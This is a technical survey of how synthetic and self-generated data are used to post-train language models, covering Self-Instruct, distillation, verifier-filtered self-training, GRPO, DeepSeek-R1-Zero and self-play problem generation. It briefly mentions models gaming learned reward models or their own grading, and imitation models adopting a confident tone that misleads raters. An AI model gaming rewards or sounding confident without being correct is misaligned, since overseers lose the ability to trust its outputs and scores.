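Developers usually teach a pretrained model to answer requests through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on instructions paired with good answers. The loss over a dataset of such pairs is:

L = −E[log p(y | x)]

Here x is the instruction, y is the answer, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives the whole answer. This is still next-token prediction, except that developers usually count only the answer's tokens. Sharma, Keh and colleagues point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that people or strong models can write y. A model can also write x.

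### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own training examples. GPT-3 was a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model with no earlier training on instructions. The method has five steps:

1. **Seed tasks.** The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. **New instructions.** GPT-3 read eight instructions at a time, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and wrote more.
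3. **Inputs and answers.** GPT-3 then wrote examples for each instruction. For classification tasks it had to choose the label first. Otherwise it favoured one label, and when the task was to find grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
4. **Filtering.** A program removed instructions that shared too much wording with existing ones, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and malformed examples. The rest joined the pool for the next round.
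5. **Training.** GPT-3 trained for two epochs on the resulting 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

The filter did not check whether answers were right. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

Training GPT-3 on examples it had written itself raised its score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The score, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer. InstructGPT-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 scored 37.9 after training on 50,000 examples from one human-made collection, and 49.5 after training on another whose tasks shared the test's style and format. Adding the synthetic examples to that second collection raised the score to 51.6. On 252 new practical requests, such as writing emails, human raters found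 the self-trained model about five percentage points behind InstructGPT-001.

Flawed examples could help this much because GPT-3 started so badly. Before fine-tuning, it mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Even a wrong answer shows a model how to respond to a request if it is the right kind of answer. Most of the gain therefore probably came from making existing abilities easier to use, as in sharpening. On the practical requests, the improvement nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions.

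### Answers from a stronger model

Wang and colleagues also kept the requests but replaced GPT-3's answers with those of a much better model, InstructGPT-003 (also called text-davinci-003). The student then did 10% better. This change turned self-training into distillation, which soon became the standard recipe. Alpaca, an open model from 2023, used Self-Instruct to generate requests and text-davinci-003 to answer them, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). A better teacher usually produces a better student. When Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on answers to the same requests, GPT-4's answers produced better models than GPT-3.5's.

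A model can also write questions for answers that people have already written. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model read human-written web pages and wrote an instruction that each page would answer. A page about pruning roses, for example, might become the answer to a gardening question. The model then selected the best pairs for training. After two rounds, the resulting model scored higher on an instruction-following leaderboard than every other model built on Meta's LLaMA without distillation.

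### Replacing human examples step by step

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured the value of human examples by replacing a growing share of them with synthetic ones while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. They used eight datasets, four for deciding whether a passage supports a claim and four for answering questions about a passage. To create the synthetic examples, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each passage along with three human-written examples, and it wrote a new claim or question with its answer. They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on each mix.

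Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a person's answer, for the question-answering datasets. The last two columns come from separate runs with 5,000 examples each, averaged over three repeats.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic | 125 human, 4,875 synthetic | 5,000 synthetic |
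|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (first questions from conversations) | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairytaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

Scores fell most on CoQA, but its results were unstable, ranging from 30 to 43 across the runs with 125 human examples. On the other datasets, removing the last human examples lowered scores by about 5 to 9 points. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generators, with student models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, though the share at which the drop began varied by language.

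Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples would help as much as adding 200 human ones. On WANLI, a dataset of claims to check, the average was about 17,700, or 88 for each human example. At that ratio, paying people is cheaper unless a human example costs more than 88 times as much as a synthetic one. The ratio was only about 6 on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia topics, where more data of either kind soon stopped helping.

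A few human examples may mainly teach the conventions of a dataset, such as how long an answer should be. GPT-3.5's questions and answers were longer than people's and stayed closer to the wording of the passage. When Ashok and May tested student models on a dataset they hadn't been trained on, the sharp drop disappeared. Accuracy instead fell steadily, for example from 83.0% with all human data to 78.9% with 75% synthetic data and 76.0% with all synthetic data. Human examples therefore had some value beyond teaching these conventions, and replacing most of them reduced accuracy in a way that was largely not visible in the original tests.

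The experiment also favored synthetic data. GPT-3.5's three examples came from the full human training set, so even the "all synthetic" data depended on human examples, and the model may have been trained on several of the datasets. By default, it wrote true claims about 90% of the time, so the researchers had to specify how many should be false.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, trained student models of 124 million to 8 billion parameters on question answering and story completion. Students trained only on synthetic examples were consistently worse than those trained only on human ones. More varied synthetic data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap may partly reflect style, because Zhu and colleagues measured the loss on human-written answers, which rises with any shift away from human wording. Adding moderately varied synthetic examples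 to human ones helped when human examples were scarce.

With newer models that have already had extensive post-training, the differences are smaller. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, compared human data with Self-Instruct data on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. These are the average scores:

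| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 71.1% | 59.5% | 46.3% |
| Self-Instruct | 71.5% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Human | 71.9% | 60.7% | 47.5% |

Self-Instruct gave between a third and a half of the gain from human data. Luo and colleagues also tested a more targeted method, which identifies skills the model lacks, generates questions about them, and keeps those to which the model gives several plausible but conflicting answers. This method beat the human data on both Qwen models, with average scores of 72.9% and 61.5%. A strong outside model checked and corrected the answers for every method, so the comparison is mainly between human-written and model-written questions.

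### Does a student learn style or ability?

By early 2023, developers of several open models had reported that imitating ChatGPT brought their models close to its quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The results looked excellent at first, with paid raters judging about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

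On Natural Questions, however, a set of factual questions with definite answers, LLaMA 13B scored 20% before imitation and 15% afterwards, against 31% for ChatGPT. More imitation data did not help on tests of general knowledge or programming either. The model did come to resemble ChatGPT more closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 81% of the time, up from 13%, and the share of the model's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

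Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that a small amount of fine-tuning only changes how it uses that knowledge. They also warned that training a model to state facts it doesn't know can teach it to guess. But imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked. LLaMA 13B scored 27% after training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. The set was too small to contain most of the facts in the test, so it probably taught the model to give short answers from what it already knew.

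Reasoning models provide a harder test of the objection. They write out long working before they answer, and a student model can train on that working. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, lists results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each answer on this exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a confident tone can't raise the score. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% after training on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to 800,000 prompts. A newer 8-billion-parameter student of a later R1 model reached 86%.

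These results are consistent with much of what Gudibande and colleagues said. They had predicted that broad imitation would need far more data or a better base model, and the reasoning students had both. The training examples also contained more to learn from, because a written solution shows a method that works on other problems, while a ChatGPT answer to a factual question gives one fact. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) argues that a teacher's reasoning can give a student new ways to reason, which reinforcement learning can then build on.

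Style and ability are hard to separate in reasoning, because checking each step or going back after a mistake is a style of writing that can also lead to more right answers. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, for small models, distilling reasoning is cheaper and works better than reinforcement learning. It also cites an argument that the structure of the reasoning may matter even more than its correctness. Developers commonly keep only reasoning that reaches the known answer, so part of the improvement comes from a verifier. The original objection still holds for facts the student never learned in pretraining.

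### Scoring the student's own writing

A student model trained on a fixed set of teacher answers learns to predict each token after text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has a 63% chance of making at least one over 100 steps. The training examples don't show how to continue after such a mistake, so further mistakes become more likely.

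Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, addressed this by having the student write the answers during training. The teacher reads the student's text and gives its own probabilities for each next token. In its most common form, the training minimises:

L = E[Σₜ KL(Sₜ ‖ Tₜ)], averaged over answers that the student writes

KL(Sₜ ‖ Tₜ) = Σᵥ Sₜ(v) log(Sₜ(v)/Tₜ(v))

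Sₜ(v) and Tₜ(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v at position t, after the same prompt and the same student-written text. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. This direction is called reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the student and teacher, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. A small student may be unable to do that, and may produce poor text as a result. Reverse KL tends to give better but less varied answers, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

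Developers often simplify the calculation by scoring only the token that the student actually wrote. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to a basic form of reinforcement learning in which each token earns the reward:

reward = log Tₜ(yₜ) − log Sₜ(yₜ)

One of Thinking Machines' examples is a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as pure arithmetic. Suppose the student gives an 80% chance to a next word that begins a calculation and 20% to "melt", while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. With natural logarithms, the first word scores −2.08 and the second scores +1.50, so training shifts the student towards "melt". In the real example, the teacher's heaviest penalties fell on words that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it followed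 predictably from the text before it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole answer a single low score without showing where it went wrong. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) separates the choice of who writes the text from the choice of how the student matches the teacher, which gives four main methods:

| Method | Who writes the answers | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
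| Fine-tuning on teacher answers | Teacher | The token the teacher chose at each position |
| Distillation on teacher text | Teacher | The teacher's probabilities at each position |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities at each position |
| Reinforcement learning with a final score | Student | One score for the whole answer |

### Cost and accuracy

In their original experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher model with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. Training the students on their own answers produced 2.1 times as much improvement as distillation on fixed data in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic.

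The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation from a much more capable model with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already been trained on a fixed set of teacher answers.

| | Starting point | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
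| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. Qwen's developers also report that it widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is one problem. The 1,800 hours also exclude the computation needed to train the teacher, which has to be done first.

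Thinking Machines repeated the comparison with a base model of the same size. Fine-tuning on teacher answers to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken 9 times as much computation as distillation if the teacher's answers already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them. These ratios are extrapolated, since nobody ran the longer fine-tuning. The teacher was Qwen's finished 8-billion-parameter model, which was no larger than the student, so the student benefited from the teacher's better training and not from a larger network.

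*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a variant of on-policy distillation that raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to above 41% on the 2024 AIME in 150 updates. Reinforcement learning reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, a smaller student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training. It partly recovered but stayed below its teacher's 64.5%, while the variant took it past that score.

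One likely reason for such failures is that the teacher may now have to judge text it would never have written, even though the student no longer has to continue unfamiliar text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* reports that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's answer gets longer. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise treats the teacher's probabilities as a reward that developers need to test on the student's own text.

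On-policy distillation also depends on the student's starting point. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a common shortcut that compares only the 16 tokens the student ranks highest. If the teacher's preferred token is not among them, training never directly raises its probability. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tunes the student on fixed examples first, so that the right tokens are at least possible. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher must also reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher needs abilities the student's earlier training did not cover, not just a higher test score.

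### Teachers that learned from people

Most of these teachers were themselves trained on human demonstrations, which limits what the comparisons can show. Suppose a developer trains a teacher on 50,000 human demonstrations, and the teacher then writes 500,000 examples for a student. If the student does as well as one trained on 500,000 human demonstrations, the developer has saved the cost of collecting 450,000 human demonstrations. The experiment measures the value of additional human demonstrations once a good teacher exists, but it doesn't show whether the first 50,000 were necessary. The student may also inherit the teacher's traits, including some that are not visible in the examples.

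Self-Instruct comes closer to testing whether developers need human demonstrations at all, because it started from GPT-3, which had no earlier instruction training. Its success suggests that 175 human-written tasks can be enough for a model to start generating its own examples. However, GPT-3 had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many questions with answers. Later experiments that start from finished chat models can't separate the effect of that writing from the effect of earlier instruction training.

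Human examples remain most valuable where no model is good enough to write them. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses human solutions to 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. It also uses 669 olympiad proofs from a mathematics coach to train Qwen3 reasoning models. But training directly on expert solutions tends to make such models worse. Experts write for other people, so they skip steps and leave out false starts, and a model that copies them learns to skip steps it still needs.

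The researchers had the model rewrite each solution in its own way. For the reasoning models, the student (the model being trained) proposes one token at a time, and a frozen copy of it that is given the expert's solution accepts or replaces each token. Training then makes the student's predictions more like those of this copy and less like those of another copy that is given only the intermediate results, because that second copy tends to jump to a known result without deriving it.

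This method used fewer than 1,000 expert solutions and raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by up to 31%. Reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems lowered that chance because the model rarely found a correct answer to learn from. The method used no stronger model, so the new information came from the human solutions, which can cost more than $1,000 each to commission.

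## What is gained when generated answers can be checked?

Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers make far fewer mistakes than a model judging its own drafts. A developer can use them to select a model's correct solutions, train the model on those, and repeat the process with the improved model.

### Sampling, checking and training

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied this idea to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with known answers, but almost no written reasoning to go with them. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, has five steps:

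1. The model reads about ten worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for every question in the dataset.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The program keeps the successful attempts and deletes the hint from them.
4. The original pretrained model trains on everything the program kept.
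5. The newly trained model goes back to step 1, and the process continues until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints, the process stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 68.8% after STaR without hints and 72.5% with them. Training GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%. A version of GPT-3 thirty times larger than GPT-J, also trained on answers alone, scored 73.0%. On school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to only 10.7%, and the hints contributed little.

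The verifier in STaR checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and the reasoning before it may be worthless. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts instead of giving hints, the model produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and training on them made it worse.

### Filtering as expectation-maximisation

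At Google DeepMind, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints, which in their early tests also produced many right answers with wrong reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, relies on many attempts per problem. Each round has two steps:

- **Generate.** The model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH dataset), or 64 to each of 2,342 programming exercises (APPS). An answer key or a set of tests gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0.
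- **Improve.** The original pretrained model trains on the solutions that earned a 1, with at most ten per problem so that easy problems don't dominate. The resulting model writes the solutions for the next round.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is a good solution. Let r(x, y) be the reward for solution y to problem x, and p(y|x) the probability that the model writes it. The model's chance of solving x is:

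s(x) = Σ r(x, y) × p(y|x), summed over all possible solutions y

Training should raise log s(x), but nobody can list all possible solutions. However, for any distribution q that contains only correct solutions:

log s(x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ p)

KL is the same measure of mismatch as in on-policy distillation. The two steps take turns raising the right-hand side:

E-step: q(y|x) = r(x, y) × p(y|x) / s(x), using the current model

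M-step: choose a new p that maximises E[log p(y|x)], averaged over solutions drawn from q

With a reward of 0 or 1, the E-step deletes the wrong solutions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the model writes one correct solution 20% of the time, another 10%, and wrong ones otherwise. Then q gives the two correct solutions probabilities of 67% and 33%. At this q the two sides of the inequality are equal, so a new model that raises the right-hand side must also have a better chance of solving the problem. The M-step is ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions that passed. The guarantee assumes unlimited samples and applies only to the training problems, so a model can keep improving on those while getting worse on new ones.

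### Checked solutions against human ones

Singh and colleagues compared ReST-EM, which trains a model on its own checked solutions, with fine-tuning on the human-written solutions that come with the MATH and APPS datasets. ReST-EM gave clearly better results, especially for PaLM 2-L, the largest model they tested. They reported that it improved MATH scores by 5.9 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.3 for PaLM 2-L, and APPS scores by 5.6 points for a small coding model and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L.

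The human data usually had one solution per problem, while the model supplied up to ten. The researchers therefore took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and trained on a single solution to each, written either by a person or by the model. Training on the model's solutions still gave better results. A different model, PaLM 2-S, also learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from a larger set of human ones.

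This comparison leaves out the roughly 2,500 problems that the model never solved, for which only human solutions would have been available. People also wrote all the problems and the answer key. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do without human solutions to problems it can solve, but not that it can do without human data.

On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round. PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so the benefit of repeating the process didn't come only from extra samples. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only a third as many problems as MATH.

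Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that a model's own solutions probably work so well because they leave it less to memorise. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new mathematics problems with solutions, and two 7-billion-parameter students trained on them. The students then wrote their own solutions to the same problems, and a program kept the ones with the right answer. Training on up to four of these per problem worked as well as training on twice as many problems and solutions from the stronger models. Even with one solution per problem, the student's own solutions beat the stronger models' by more than one point. The pretrained model gave the student's wording a higher probability than the stronger models' wording. This fits the finding that expert solutions can harm a reasoning model until the model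 rewrites them.

But adding more of the student's own solutions eventually stopped helping, and on school arithmetic it raised the error rate. Some solutions contained a wrong or irrelevant step and still reached the right answer. When Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted such steps, the model trained on those solutions did worse than the model that wrote them.

### Learning from wrong answers

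ReST-EM throws wrong solutions away. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses them too, by making them less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of solutions, and a program gives each a reward r. The weight of a solution in training is:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

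A positive A raises the probability of the solution and a negative A lowers it. These are the weights for a group of 16 with rewards of 0 and 1:

| Right solutions out of 16 | Weight of each right one | Weight of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures count for much more than routine ones. But if all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the question, as in STaR without hints. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version.

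A wrong solution usually contains many good steps, and GRPO lowers the probability of all of them. Setlur and colleagues instead tried to locate the mistake. They cut a wrong solution off after each step and had the model finish it several times. If 80% of the continuations reach the right answer after the second step and only 10% after the third, the third step is probably the mistake. They then trained the model to prefer a correct solution over the part of the wrong one that ends with that step. This improved the model as much as training on eight times as much of the original data from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini. When they paired whole right and wrong solutions without locating the mistake, the model did not improve. Wrong answers were therefore useful in this experiment only with the extra computation needed to locate the mistakes.

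### Reasoning without human demonstrations

The best-known test of RLVR at scale is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from its pretrained 671-billion-parameter model and skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the requested format. Over 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 solutions per question, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it used the most common of 16 answers to each question. The solutions became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although its post-training included no examples of this.

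R1-Zero's base model had probably seen examples of reasoning in pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pretraining corpus contained no deliberately added synthetic data, but it included a large amount of mathematics and code, along with many web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer with a strong base model, hard questions and a reliable verifier can skip demonstrations in post-training, but not that reasoning can appear without human or model-written examples anywhere in training.

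R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. An early version followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6% on one test) but fell to 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Further reinforcement learning brought the AIME score back up. DeepSeek then used a filtering step much like ReST-EM's. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model wrote candidate solutions, and the best went into a set of about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning. The final R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 83.3% on following instructions.

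DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a model can find ways to score well on them without being right. The same happens when a model grades itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that a model's own verdicts worked about as well as an answer key on school arithmetic until accuracy suddenly collapsed. Supplying true answers for 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse.

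### Models that write their own problems

All of these methods need a supply of problems, which people or stronger models have to write. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write the problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program might remove duplicates from a list and add up what remains, so that the input [2, 2, 5] gives 7. The model is given two of the three parts and has to work out the third, which can be the output, a possible input or the program itself. Running the programs in Python filters out broken problems and checks the answers. The process can start from a single trivial program (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

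The proposer has to write problems of useful difficulty. In Absolute Zero its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no program to check answers. Its solver attempts each question several times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives R-Zero's reward for the questioner as:

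reward = 1 − 2 × |s − ½|

Here, s is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The table compares the two rewards when the solver makes eight attempts.

| Attempts that are correct (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes solve, while R-Zero favours those on which the solver's answers are evenly split. Both use difficulty to estimate how much the solver would learn from a problem, but a hard problem, such as an obscure trick question, might teach it nothing useful.

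Absolute Zero trained models only on programming problems they generated themselves. This raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.9 points, and that of the coding version by 15.2. Larger coding models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Averaged over mathematics and code, the method also scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers to post-training, since the Qwen models had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code.

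### Where self-written problems run out

R-Zero's gains were smaller and did not last. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

Li and colleagues traced part of the decline to questions with no valid answer, for instance because a condition was missing. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps questions on which the solver's answers agree moderately often, and this filter lowered the share further. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid, probably because the solver's answers to an ill-posed question tend to scatter, as they do for a valid question of the right difficulty. To test whether invalid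 questions harmed the solver, the researchers trained it on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then on the same set with those 507 repaired. The final score was 46.5% with the original set and 49.9% with the repaired one.

The questions also became repetitive. R-Zero penalises the questioner for similar wording, but the questioner could change the wording or the numbers and still ask for the same calculation. By the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample, and R-Zero's check for similar wording had split the largest type into 22 groups as if they were different. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) attributes this narrowing partly to training each questioner from the previous one, and instead starts each new questioner from the latest solver.

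Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeats. This prevented the collapse, but the score reached 51.6% within five rounds and only 51.9% after ten. R-Quest is also less self-contained than R-Zero, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, labelled which of the initial training questions were valid and supplied the answers. This initial training directly raised the score by only 0.9 points, but some of its data stayed in the training mix in every round and gave the solver an outside reference that R-Zero lacks.

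Other systems have stalled for lack of variety without collapsing. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports that accuracy on a geospatial reasoning task rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and then levelled off, but kept improving when the researchers added new queries. *J-Zero* (2026), which tried the approach on tasks with no answer key, reports that judging was the problem, because the better and worse answers became more alike as the tasks got harder.

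Several systems from late 2026 keep a strict check on the answers and change how they reward the proposer. *CompassPlay* (2026) grades the solver with Python or the proof checker Lean, and rewards the proposer for the direction in which a problem moves the solver rather than for difficulty alone. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) re-measures after each round which problems the solver finds moderately hard, and rewards the proposer for writing problems with a similar structure, which worked better than a simple pass-or-fail reward. These designs address the repetition and the poor measure of difficulty, while the outside checker prevents the solver from learning its own mistakes as correct answers.

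### New abilities or more frequent right answers?

All of these methods reward solutions that the model already produces some of the time. They may therefore add no ability and only make existing right answers more frequent, as in sharpening. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

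pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over the problems

Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes a model's chances as follows:

| | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has lost a problem that the original could solve with patience.

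Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could, and they gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k, as one would expect if the teacher had supplied something new.

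With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems the base model had solved, at least one solution was sound. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the pattern was the same for programming problems.

Related work has found other signs of narrowing. Luo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, after training on accumulated synthetic data, improved at school arithmetic topics where it was already strong but got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that training in the style of STaR often harms calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Some gains may not depend on the reward. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, cite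 an experiment in which Qwen's mathematics models improved with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the models must already have had the skill. Absolute Zero and most tests of R-Zero used Qwen models, so their gains may partly reflect existing skill, although R-Quest also improved a Llama model by 5.8 points.

### Replies to the pass@k result

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems and left open whether much longer training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its base model had failed on every attempt. The benefit was largest on tasks where the base model was weak. On some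 mathematics tests, where the base model was already strong, the number of solvable problems stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

Another reply, from Wen and colleagues in 2025, is that pass@k overrates base models by counting lucky answers. When they counted a problem as solved only if a model judged the reasoning correct as well, the trained model stayed ahead at large k. This is in some tension with the sound solutions that Yue and colleagues found by hand, though Yue's team read only a small number.

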